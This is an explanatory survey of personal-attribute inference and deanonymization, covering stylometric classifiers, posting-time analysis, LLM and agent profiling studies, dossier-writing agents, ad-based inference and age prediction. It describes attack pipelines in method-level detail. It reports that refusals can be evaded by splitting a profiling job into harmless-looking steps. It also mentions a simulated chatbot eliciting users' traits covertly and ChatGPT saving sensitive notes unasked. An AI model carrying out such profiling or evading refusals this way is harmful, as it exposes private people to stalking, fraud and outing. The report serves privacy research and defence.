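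The directory's tree runs from broad subjects down to narrow ones. Viejo regards broad interests such as science as fairly harmless and still useful for personalising results, whereas narrow ones can be sensitive. For example, an interest in a subcategory for one disease may reveal far more about a user than an interest in "Health".

Viejo builds the profile from posts because past searches can be misleading. People search for things that do not generally interest them, type vague queries in the hope of better suggestions, and share computers with others. But according to the slides, there is no proof that any search engine profiles its users with weighted categories like these. A defence that distorts such a profile may therefore have less effect on whatever profile a real service keeps.

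### Author profiling from word choice and style

Author profiling infers attributes from how people write as well as what they write about. The classifier's input is usually a set of counts of content words, such as "homework" or "mortgage", which give clues to age, and function words, such as "the", "but" and "my", which people use whatever the topic. Many systems also count short sequences of characters, which capture word endings, spelling habits and emoticons.

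A single word is weak evidence of an author's gender, but a text contains many words. Suppose some words each make up 0.3% of women's writing and 0.2% of men's, and others show the reverse pattern. Each use of a word from the first group multiplies the odds that the author is a woman by 1.5, and each use of one from the second divides them by 1.5. If the odds start even, an author who uses 12 words from the first group and 8 from the second has odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, of being a woman, which is a probability of about 84%. The real figure would be less certain, because words tend to occur together and so are not independent evidence.

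The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes a study that inferred bloggers' age and gender from the parts of speech, function words, hyperlinks and content words in 71,000 blogs. When 130 people judged the gender of Twitter users from their tweets, only 5% did better than a classifier that counted character sequences.

Results from separate studies are hard to compare, so researchers also hold shared evaluations in which every team uses the same data. The best-known series, PAN, has included author profiling since 2013. In its 2018 competition, mentioned earlier, the best entry identified gender with 82.2% accuracy. The neural network in *Multi-Language Neural Network Model with Advance Preprocessor for Gender Classification* (Raiyani, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2018) reached only 72.8% on the English tweets, so the choice of method made a considerable difference.

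Wiegmann, Stein and Potthast (2019) describe a 2019 task to predict the gender, year of birth, fame and occupation of 48,335 celebrities from their tweets. Celebrities are convenient to study because they write a lot and many facts about them are public. But they also try to maintain a consistent public image, sometimes with the help of agents, so a classifier trained on them may work less well for ordinary users.

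### What posting times reveal

Parra-Arnau, Gómez Mármol and colleagues, in *Shall I post this now?*, describe how a profiler can use the times of a user's posts, even when the text reveals nothing about the user. The profiler calculates the share of posts made in each hour of the day, which gives a profile of 24 numbers. It can do the same for days of the week or months of the year. Encrypting a message doesn't hide when the user sent it, and reading timestamps takes far less computing than analysing text and pictures.

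The daily gap in posting shows roughly when someone sleeps, which hints at their time zone. If a user never posts between 04:00 and 11:00 UTC, that fits a night's sleep in Lima, or in New York in winter. Parra-Arnau and colleagues suggest that posting times could also show whether a user is unemployed, married or on holiday. Two accounts with the same unusual rhythm might belong to one person, and linking them would help with deanonymization.

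The paper's main example is religion. It cites a report that Facebook and Twitter users in the Middle East are generally most active after iftar, the evening meal that ends the day's fast during Ramadan. Activity peaks just after the meal in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and around midnight in Saudi Arabia. The paper illustrates the danger with a hypothetical job applicant in Texas who never mentions religion online. An interviewer sees that the applicant's posting pattern changes during Ramadan every year and concludes that the applicant is Muslim.

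Ramadan begins about 11 days earlier each year, so a change in a user's activity that moves with it is hard to attribute to summer holidays or exams. With several years of posts, this could be quite strong evidence. But the regional figures describe whole populations, and Parra-Arnau and colleagues do not measure how often the inference would be right for individuals. In a mostly Muslim country, other people's evenings may well shift during Ramadan too, so the pattern would distinguish the user less clearly.

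### Why classifiers fail on new data

Most of these accuracy figures come from tests in which the training and test users belonged to the same dataset. Accuracy usually drops when a profiler applies the classifier to another platform, period or population.

The most basic problem in transferring a model between platforms is that the inputs may not match. A model with weights for Facebook pages has none for search queries. One solution is to translate both into the same topic categories, much as Viejo's method does with posts. The survey of targeted advertising describes a study that trained models on Likes and used them to predict people's age, gender, religion and political views from their searches. Roy and colleagues put the accuracy of these predictions at up to 80%, so transfer between platforms is possible.

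Base rates also differ between sites. MovieLens has 2.5 men for every woman, while Flixster, another film site that Bhagat and colleagues used, has 1.7 women for every man. A classifier trained on MovieLens in effect starts from odds of 2.5 to 1 that a user is a man. On Flixster, the starting odds should be 1 to 1.7, so the classifier's odds are too high by a factor of 2.5 × 1.7, or 4.25. If it gives a Flixster user a 75% chance of being a man (odds of 3 to 1), the corrected odds are 3/4.25, or about 0.71. That is a probability of only 41%, so the prediction changes from man to woman. A profiler who knows the new base rate can easily make this correction.

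Signals that have changed their meaning are harder to correct for. A regression fitted in 2012 might predict that fans of a certain singer are about 20, and it would still predict this for people who have stayed fans and are now in their thirties. Slang and hashtags go out of date even faster. Meanings also vary between places. A rule based on posting times in Qatar, where activity peaks just after iftar, would miss many users in Saudi Arabia, where the peak comes around midnight.

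People also write differently in a hotel review than in a tweet, so a classifier may learn features of the setting along with features of the author. PAN's organisers tested this by including blogs, tweets and hotel reviews in 2014, and by training on one type of text and testing on another in 2016. A classifier trained on one type of text works well on another only if the two are fairly similar. Otherwise, the profiler needs new examples from users whose attributes are known, and these may be hard to find on a site where few people disclose them.

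## Profiling by large language models and AI agents

Unlike the classifiers in the previous two sections, a large language model needs no labelled examples for each new attribute. An attacker can give it a user's comments and ask it almost anything about that person.

A language model can also use clues that are too rare for a classifier that counts words, which learns nothing from a phrase that only one person has ever written. In one of the synthetic comments that Staab and colleagues published, the writer mentions their baptism, and then a walk with their mother around ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum. The ruins are presumably the Parthenon, so the writer probably comes from Athens. In another comment, a Swiss student recalls having to do "RS" before university. RS is basic military training, which is compulsory only for men, so the student is probably a man.

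### The first systematic test

In 2023, Staab and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how well language models make such inferences. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, all from communities where people were likely to mention personal details. They read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could infer about eight attributes and how certain they were. This gave 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". They then gave the comments to nine language models and asked for three guesses per attribute.

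GPT-4 was the most accurate. Its first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and at least one of its three guesses did in 95.2%. Larger models were generally more accurate. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%.

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Current location | 86.2% |
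| Age (generally within five years) | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income (five bands) | 62.5% |

The location result is particularly impressive because the model had to name a place without a list of options. The income figure comes from only about 40 labels.

These percentages measure agreement with the researchers' labels, because nobody asked the Reddit users to confirm them. Two researchers independently labelled about a quarter of the data. Where both were fairly certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of the labels they agreed on. Some of its apparent errors may therefore be due to doubtful labels.

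The test also covered only attributes that a person could infer from the profile. There were about two labels per user, out of a possible eight, so the 85.5% does not mean that GPT-4 could infer 85.5% of everyone's attributes. But the researchers, unlike the models, could use a search engine and see which community each comment came from. They needed the community's name, such as a group about Houston, for 51 of the labels, and GPT-4 inferred many of these from the text alone.

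GPT-4 might have memorized the comments during training. To check, the researchers gave models the beginnings of 720 long comments and asked for the rest. The models they could test reproduced little except widely copied text, such as well-known jokes and web addresses.

Labelling the profiles by hand took 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed them all in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or roughly 4 cents per profile instead of $4.30. It was about 240 times faster partly because it ran eight requests at once, which an attacker could also do.

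Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that tries to find out its users' place of residence, age and sex through friendly conversation. They used GPT-4 to play both the chatbot and the users, and instructed the simulated users not to reveal these attributes. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 60.3% of the time for place of residence and 67.9% for sex. The result for sex is less impressive because random guessing would be right about half the time. Real people might be more or less guarded than the simulated users.

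### A benchmark without real people

The researchers did not publish their Reddit dataset because it would have exposed the people in it. This made it hard for others to compare methods on the same data. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) introduced SynthPAI, a benchmark that avoids the problem by using invented people. Language models played 300 characters with set attributes and wrote 7,823 comments in 103 discussion threads. People then verified the attribute labels.

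Human readers could not tell SynthPAI's synthetic comments from real ones, and experiments on them led to the same qualitative conclusions as experiments on real data, so SynthPAI is useful for ranking models and defences. It is weaker evidence about how often an attack would succeed on real users, who also joke, lie and change jobs. Each character has only 26 comments on average, and a model writing in character may leave clues that are unusually easy for another model to recognise.

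### Agents that collect and sort the evidence

An active Reddit user may write hundreds of comments, most of which reveal nothing and some of which contradict each other. Du and colleagues found that simply giving all of them to a language model and asking for a profile worked poorly. Their system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among four AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps, often with tools such as web search. The agents have different roles:

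- The strategist decides what to do next.
- The retriever collects the user's posts and comments, ten at a time.
- The extractor looks for personal details and records each one with the evidence for it and a confidence score from 1 to 5.
- The summariser adds these details to the profile, removes duplicates and tries to resolve contradictions.

The cycle repeats until no posts are left. The system carries forward a compact profile instead of the full text, so it can handle users with more than 1,500 comments.

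AutoProfiler has no fixed list of attributes. One user wondered whether they would fit comfortably into a Mazda Miata, a small sports car, which is a clue to their height. The system recorded about 86 attributes per user for 250 Reddit users with an average of 857 posts and comments. Du and colleagues estimate that it worked over 120 times as fast as human profilers, at a fiftieth of the cost.

Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the recorded attributes for invented details. They judged every attribute with a confidence score of 4 or 5 to be correct, and over 98% of all attributes had such scores. However, they did not know who the users were, so they could only check whether the posts supported each attribute. If someone had lied about being a surgeon, "surgeon" would count as correct. Users had also probably disclosed many of the attributes, and a stated fact is easier to extract than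 an unstated one is to infer. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) puts AutoProfiler's accuracy at 85–92%, which is probably a better guide than the near-perfect result on Reddit.

### Profiling from a username

An attacker may be able to profile a user without collecting the posts. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave language models with web access only the username of an account on X (formerly Twitter) and asked them for the user's gender, age group, socioeconomic status and political orientation.

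For the first test, the researchers created 48 fake accounts, one for each combination of these attributes, and had GPT-4o write the posts. X suspended 21 of them, leaving 27. With so few accounts, a measured accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 percentage points. The second test used the accounts of 1,384 people who had answered a survey in 2018, so the researchers knew the true answers.

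Alizadeh and colleagues describe the accuracy as moderate to high and broadly comparable to that of earlier methods. The age results are particularly hard to interpret because one of the four age groups covered ages 25 to 64. The median age in the original survey sample was 33, so a model could have done well by always choosing that group.

On the nearly empty fake accounts, the models relied heavily on names and profile pictures, which biased their guesses about gender and politics. This bias largely disappeared for the real, more active accounts. A model may also answer questions about an account without having looked at it. One model, from the French company Mistral, got most answers wrong and, when asked to explain, replied that it could not access individual accounts.

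### From a profile to a name

All of these systems build a profile but don't identify the person. Lermen and colleagues also attempted deanonymization, first by having an AI agent search the web for the person described in a profile. They needed users whose identity they could verify, so they chose 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model produced the profiles by summarising each member's activity and removing names, links and other direct identifiers.

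It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and gave no name in the rest. About 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, which works out to about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that profiles linking to their owner's LinkedIn page are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Their owners are not trying to hide, and they probably mention their employer or city more freely than someone who is. A more realistic test used interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right, which is 27% of those it tried to identify and 7% of all the scientists interviewed. The researchers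 had no answer key, so these figures depend on their judgement.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

The agent's web searches made it hard to tell which part of the attack was responsible for its success. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second attack that matches accounts within a fixed collection of profiles. In the main test, they started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The attack has four stages:

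1. Extract. A language model turns each person's posts into a short description covering facts such as their work, interests and location.
2. Search. Software converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each LinkedIn profile, it finds the 100 Hacker News accounts with the closest embeddings.
3. Reason. A cheap language model picks the most likely account from these 100, or none. A more capable model then compares that account with the LinkedIn profile in detail.
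4. Calibrate. The attack attaches a confidence score to each match, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen score. A stricter threshold gives fewer matches but makes a larger share of them correct.

Suppose a LinkedIn profile belongs to a database engineer who studied in Toronto and now works for a shipping company. The search stage might return many database engineers, some in Toronto. A model that reads the descriptions can detect that one complains about port software and that another was still at school when the engineer started work. The embeddings may miss such details because each one compresses a whole description into a single list of numbers.

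For comparison, the researchers adapted the method that matched Netflix ratings to IMDb profiles. The adapted version uses a fixed list of 332 features, such as programming languages, employers and cities, and gives more weight to rare ones. Recall here is the share of people whose account the attack finds.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
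| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning added | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full attack found about 445 of the 987 people and named the wrong account for four or five others. The Netflix method found about one person. Reasoning mattered most at high precision, because similar embeddings often belong to different people with similar careers.

The attack became less effective as the number of candidates grew, but only slowly. Recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project about 45% for a million candidates, an extrapolation well beyond their data.

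People who share more are easier to match. In another test, the researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit users' activity into posts from the main film community and posts from smaller film communities. The attack could use only the users' opinions of films. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film on both sides of the split, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Splitting single accounts avoids relying on people who advertise their identity. But someone who keeps a separate account for privacy may deliberately write about other things there, which would make them harder to match.

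### When most people have no match

In the LinkedIn test, every person had a Hacker News account among the candidates. Most people on LinkedIn do not, and a real attacker would sometimes match them to a stranger. Lermen and colleagues express the effect as

precision = π*t* / (π*t* + π*w* + (1 − π)*f*),

where π is the share of people who have a matching account. For people who do have one, *t* is the share whom the attack matches correctly and *w* the share whom it matches to the wrong account. For people who have none, *f* is the share whom it matches to someone anyway.

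Suppose *t* is 50%, *w* is 3% and *f* is 5%. If everyone has a matching account, precision is 0.50/0.53, or about 94%. If only one person in ten has one, precision falls to about 51% because of the base rate problem, even though the three rates are unchanged.

Lermen and colleagues argue that biased test data mainly affects recall, because a well-calibrated attack should not make more wrong guesses about ordinary users. This seems plausible for the rates *w* and *f*, but precision also depends on π, which an attacker rarely knows.

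They tested this on another set of Reddit users, splitting each user's comments into an earlier and a later profile a year apart. They report that the attack would still find about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. The evidence for this is thin, because the test included only about 5,000 users without a match. To reach that precision, the attack could wrongly match at most about one in a million such users, so it must have made no false matches in the test at the chosen threshold. But it could easily have made none even if its true false-match rate were one in 10,000, and precision would then be only about 8%.

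### Dossiers on volunteers

In December 2026, a group that included some of the same researchers moved from studying pseudonymous accounts to profiling named people. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can query online. The agent needs a name and enough information to distinguish the person from others with the same name. Its sources included public registers, photographs and commercial services that search leaked data, according to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026). The agent had no access to closed government or company systems.

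The researchers compared the agent with three professional private investigators on 88 questions about seven volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their normal online tools, including AI. They answered 55% of the questions correctly, taking about four hours per case at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it reached 78% and answered 15 questions that none of the investigators had.

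The comparison is somewhat unfair to the investigators, who could not interview anyone or visit places as they normally would. Seven people are also too few to show how the agent would do on people with little online presence. Still, the agent did much better than the investigators at a quarter of the cost.

In a separate test, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, and 89 of them read theirs in full and rated it. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The volunteers rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rates. They reported a median of 11 surprising findings, and 27% thought the information could do serious harm.

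The agent uncovered some things that the volunteers believed they had hidden. It reconstructed the dates of one person's relationships and found that two overlapped, exposing an affair. It discovered that another volunteer had a family tie to a senior military officer and that a third had a relative in a psychiatric institution. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) describes a volunteer whose father had disappeared years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. The agent also linked people to their anonymous accounts and found home addresses, including one that its owner was sure had never appeared online.

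Many of the clues came from friends, relatives or technical records. For example, the agent inferred time zones from Git commits, the timestamped records of changes to code. Posting times can be used in the same way, but few people think of a code change as personal information. The agent also guessed the addresses of parts of websites to find pages that an ordinary search would miss.

Nearly 97% of the volunteers also found at least one error in their dossiers, although a detailed check of 20 dossiers found that only about 3% of the claims were false. These figures are compatible because each dossier contains many claims. If each claim has an independent 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one error. One dossier identified a Facebook page for a family's cat as the volunteer's sister. Another falsely stated that a volunteer had exaggerated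 their achievements, an accusation the volunteer thought could end a career. A reader who has confirmed several surprising facts in a dossier may well believe a false claim in it too.

The volunteers may differ from the people who most need privacy, since someone with a dangerous secret is unlikely to agree to an investigation and might also leave fewer traces. Those who finished the survey may also differ from those who did not, because an alarming dossier might make a person either keener or more reluctant to rate it. The percentages are therefore a rough guide at best to the wider population. The individual discoveries are stronger evidence, because each shows that public sources can reveal a secret its owner thought safe.

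### How high costs used to protect people

Most of the facts in these dossiers were available before AI agents existed, but they were scattered across old forum posts, registers and other people's photographs. Collecting them took so long that hardly anyone would do it to profile an ordinary person. Paleka and colleagues argue that agents are weakening this protection, often called practical obscurity, and Lermen and colleagues make the same argument about pseudonyms. In their view, language models mostly use signals that a skilled investigator would also recognise, but at a far lower cost.

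| Task | Cost with people | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a few attributes from a Reddit profile (Staab and colleagues) | about $4.30 | about $0.04 |
| Answer 55% of intrusive questions about a person (Paleka and colleagues) | $284 | $16 |
| Write a full dossier (Paleka and colleagues) | about $2,200, from volunteers' estimates | about $100 |

A lower cost can make new crimes profitable. Suppose a fraudster gains $5,000 from one target in 100, an average of $50 per target. Hiring an investigator at $284 per target would lose money, but using an AI agent at $16 would leave a profit of $34. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which AI agents built comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets from public information, then wrote phishing emails that people clicked on about as often as those written by human experts.

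Cost still limits the more thorough methods. Full dossiers on a million people would cost about $100 million, which a government might afford but most criminals could not. Inferring a few attributes for each person would cost only about $40,000 in total. An attacker could therefore profile everyone this way first and compile full dossiers only on the most promising targets.

Lower cost may not be the whole explanation, since the agent also answered questions that the investigators could not. The investigators might have found the answers with more time, but 12% of the volunteers doubted that a human professional could have compiled their dossier at all.

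### Limits on scraping and refusals by AI models

Lermen and colleagues suggest that sites could limit how quickly software can read user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk downloads. These measures would mostly hinder attacks on large numbers of people, because a stalker interested in one person needs only a few pages. Restrictions also do not protect data that others have already copied. Staab and colleagues, for example, took the Reddit comments for their study from a public archive. Closing official data interfaces does not stop a model from opening a site's web pages either, as Alizadeh and colleagues showed with X accounts.

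AI companies could also train their models to refuse to profile people. In Staab and colleagues' test, the models from OpenAI and Meta refused none of the requests, those from Anthropic refused 2.8% and those from Google 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments about subjects such as domestic violence, so a filter for sensitive topics may have caused them. In 2025, the models that could open X accounts never refused to profile them. Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that companies block this ability in public products and keep it available to verified researchers.

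Refusals are hard to enforce because an attacker can divide the work into harmless-looking steps, such as summarizing some comments or choosing which of several descriptions fits best. Recruiters and market researchers make similar requests every day. An earlier attack on the Anthropic interviews got past a model's safeguards this way. Lermen and colleagues are therefore pessimistic that companies can block deanonymization, although they think monitoring and refusals might help somewhat. An attacker can also run a downloadable model on their own computer, where no company can monitor its use.

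An agent's long investigation may be easier to recognise than a request for a summary, since the agent has to keep searching for the same person. According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a serious form of misuse. They also propose testing models for this ability before release, as companies do for cyberattacks. Among their volunteers, 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help.

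The researchers also tried to mislead their agent about one volunteer. They thanked a fictional girlfriend in the acknowledgements of a paper, changed a birth year and home town on social media, and slightly altered the dates of internships on LinkedIn. The agent compared these details with other sources and noted in its dossier that the volunteer seemed to be engaging in mild deliberate obfuscation. Only the fictional girlfriend had a noticeable effect, making the agent spend just 5% more of its budget. A few altered facts are unlikely to fool an agent that can check them against records the user does not control, but one case with small, easily reversed changes cannot show that false information never works.

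## What online services infer in practice and what the law allows

The accuracy figures given so far come from researchers who tested what a profiler could infer. It is harder to find out what companies actually infer, because they keep their methods secret and show users only part of the result. Outsiders have to rely on the interests listed on settings pages, the ads people see, and the copies of their data that users can download.

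### How advertising platforms assign interests

Advertising platforms usually ask people for basic facts, such as their age, when they sign up and infer their interests from what they do afterwards. *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players* (Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Facebook, Google, LinkedIn and Twitter do this. Facebook records the pages people follow, the posts they like and the comments they write. Google can use searches, YouTube and Android phones, and LinkedIn has the skills its members list. All four use cookies to track visits to other websites.

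Facebook and Twitter each use an algorithm to turn users' activity into labels such as "Italian cuisine", and advertisers choose which labels to target. Facebook lets an advertiser add a second label to narrow the audience to people who have both, whereas a second label on Twitter widens the audience to people who have either.

To check the labels, Caravaca and colleagues recruited 154 people from 25 countries and gave them a browser extension that copied the interests listed on each platform's settings pages. The participants rated the relevance of 45,310 interests from one to five stars, without knowing which platform had assigned each one.

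| Source of the labels | Median number per user | Relevant (4–5 stars) | Irrelevant (1–2 stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67 | 42.0% | 37.9% |
| Google | 43 | 40.1% | 39.5% |
| Facebook | 317 | 38.6% | 44.4% |
| Twitter | 230 | 36.7% | 48.4% |
| Browsing history | 25 | 46.7% | 34.2% |

The last row shows a simple method the researchers built for comparison. It used a topic model from Google's Chrome browser to label the websites each participant had visited in the previous two months, then kept the 25 most frequent topics. It did better than all four platforms, perhaps partly because its topics are broad, and broad labels are easier to get right. On Facebook and Twitter, the labels participants found relevant tended to be much more common than the ones they found irrelevant.

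The finding that under half of the interests were relevant depends on not counting three-star ratings as relevant. If they were counted, the share would exceed 50% on every platform, though only just on Twitter. The participants were also mostly men and mostly under 36. Still, participants rated more than a third of each platform's labels irrelevant.

Of the interests that advertisers used to target Facebook ads at participants, 61.5% were relevant, compared with 38.6% of all the interests Facebook had assigned to participants. Caravaca and colleagues conclude that platforms know which labels are reliable and do not tell users. That is plausible, but advertisers also prefer common interests, which tend to be more accurate, so the gap doesn't prove that platforms secretly rank labels by reliability.

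Google's settings pages also listed demographic attributes. Participants said Google had their gender right in 94% of cases and their age group in 84%. These figures may overstate how well Google infers these attributes, since many people provide both when they open an account. Google was less accurate on attributes that people rarely state, with 66% correct for home ownership, which had only two options, and 59% for the industry a person works in.

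### What a wrong label can do

If a platform wrongly infers that a user likes gardening, the user sees a few useless ads. A profile full of errors might protect its owner, as decoys are meant to, but the errors hide little if the platform can tell which labels to trust.

Wrong labels are also as useful as correct ones for singling a person out. Caravaca and colleagues cite their earlier finding that four rare interests, or 22 random ones, identify one Facebook user with 90% probability. An advertiser who knew enough of somebody's labels could send an ad to that person alone, perhaps as part of a fraud. The rare labels, which identify people best, were also the ones most often wrong.

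The harm can be much greater when the label is sensitive. The same researchers had earlier found that Facebook attached sensitive ad interests to 43% of EU citizens. If a teenager shares a computer with hostile parents, ads for gay dating sites could cause serious trouble at home even if the inference was wrong.

### What a person's ads reveal

Anyone who can see which ads a person receives can try to infer that person's attributes from them. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Ads Become Profiles*, using 435,314 ad impressions from 891 Australian Facebook users. The users volunteered to install a browser plugin that recorded their ads between 2021 and 2023, and they answered questions about themselves.

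Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash first described every ad in words. It then read the descriptions from one browsing session at a time and noted what they suggested about the user. Finally, it combined the notes from all of a user's sessions into a profile.

| Attribute | Gemini's accuracy | Always guessing the volunteers' most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9% | 63.5% |
| Employment (three groups) | 62.0% | 56.7% |
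| Education (three groups) | 44.9% | at least 39% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 41.2% | at least 21% |
| Party preference (five groups) | 39.9% | at least 24% |
| Income (eleven brackets) | 9.1% | at least 9% |

Chen and colleagues compared the model with guesses based on national statistics. This made the model look better than it was, because the volunteers were far from typical of Australia. Always guessing the nationally most common party preference, for instance, was right for only 3.1% of them. The last column therefore uses a stricter baseline, calculated from the published scores. Since that party group contained 3.1% of the volunteers, the other four groups shared 96.9%, so always guessing the largest would be right for at least 24%.

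By this standard, the ads clearly revealed something about gender and age. The model's age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. For education, it was at most six percentage points better than the baseline, and it could not identify income brackets at all. The result for party preference is hard to judge because the true baseline could be well above 24%. However, the model did better than the national guesses on a measure that gives every party equal weight, so the ads probably revealed something about party preference too. The claim in the study's abstract that models can "accurately reconstruct" party preference, employment and education is too strong for these figures.

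Ads can leak a user's attributes even when advertisers don't choose sensitive audiences. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed the options for targeting people by political beliefs, health causes, religion or sexual orientation. But its algorithm still tends to show each ad to people who are likely to respond, so the mix of ads that somebody sees reflects their attributes. Some of these, such as gender, will be facts that the user told Facebook rather than inferences.

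Chen and colleagues think the most likely attacker is the maker of a browser extension, such as an ad blocker or a coupon finder. Many extensions already have permission to read the pages a user visits, so they could copy the ads without arousing suspicion. The user would not have to post anything, and Facebook would have no record of the profiling. It would also be cheap, since the researchers estimate that the model did the analysis for less than a two-hundredth of the cost of human judges.

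### Age inferred from account activity

Companies say little about most of their inferences, but several now describe how they estimate users' ages. They do this because governments want them to keep children away from certain features, and anyone can enter a false date of birth.

The signals Instagram uses to estimate users' ages include posts about birthdays or school, the posts a person likes or lingers on, who their friends are, and when they log in (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*). Someone who is always offline during school hours is probably of school age. Meta says its software also looks for clues such as height and bone structure in photographs. YouTube relies on the videos people watch.

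Chatbots have started to do the same. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company looks at the general topics a user discusses, when and how they use ChatGPT, and how old the account is. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave and can change later, so an adult account may switch to the teenage version after months of normal use. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age as a signal.

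Age prediction spread quickly in 2026. Meta first used it in the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, where it moved millions of accounts into restricted "Teen Accounts". In May the company extended it on Instagram to Brazil and all 27 EU countries, according to PPC Land's *Meta's AI can now spot underage users by their bone structure*. Ruchica S's *Instagram's AI Thinks You're a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?* reports that Meta was expanding the checks worldwide by the autumn.

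In the United States, age inference has also become a legal duty for Meta. State authorities accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook children. The main settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* reports that a federal judge entered the judgment on 26 August 2026. Within a year of the judgment's effective date, Meta must assess the age of every Facebook and Instagram user in those jurisdictions. It can use commercial products, such as face scans, or its own methods.

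The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, quotes the judgment's limits on the share of minors whom a method may wrongly class as adults (EFF, 2026).

| Method | Deadline | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial products | 1 year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own methods | 1 year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own methods | 2 years | 5% | 10% |

The limits don't account for minors who get around the check, for example by asking an older friend to sit for the face scan, so real error rates could be higher.

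EFF points out that nothing limits the opposite error, classing adults as minors. This matters because adults far outnumber teenagers on most services. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are aged 13 to 17, and that a model catches 95 of them but also flags 5% of the 900 adults. It then puts 140 people into teen accounts, and 45 of them, about a third, are adults. Meta could meet its targets for minors by lowering the score at which its model flags a user, which would put more adults into teen accounts.

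Few companies publish error rates. OpenAI's help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect". Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. There is no matching figure for adults classed as minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adult subscribers who were put in the teenage version.

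Adults whom Meta misclassifies as teens under the settlement face the restrictions on teen accounts. By default, users with these accounts cannot open Facebook or Instagram between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messages, and are limited to two hours a day across both. New users who decline the age check are treated the same way after 14 days, whatever age they state.

The judgment requires Meta to offer a clear way to appeal, decide in good time and explain the result, but it does not specify what evidence is enough. At OpenAI, an adult who wants to correct a wrong age prediction has to send an outside company, Persona, a selfie or a government identity document, either of which is more sensitive than the prediction. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age.

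The judgment also limits how long Meta may keep data that it collected only to check ages. But these limits do not apply to the resulting label, "teen" or "adult", so Meta may keep that label after deleting the data it was inferred from.

### Chatbot memories as profiles

ChatGPT can also save notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied these notes in data that 80 users had requested from OpenAI and donated. It found 2,050 notes, belonging to 65 of the users. In 96% of cases, the message that led to the note contained no request to save anything, such as "remember" or "note that".

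According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked but should not save sensitive ones unless the user requests it. Yet about 7% of the notes contained information on subjects that European law gives extra protection, such as health or religion, and 35% of the participants had notes containing health information. These shares are approximate because a language model labelled the notes, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

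Most of the notes recorded what users had disclosed rather than inferences about them. Dash and colleagues used a language model to compare each note with the user's messages. It classified 77% of the notes as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak support or none. For instance, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. The main change is that ChatGPT gathers remarks scattered over months of conversation into one short list.

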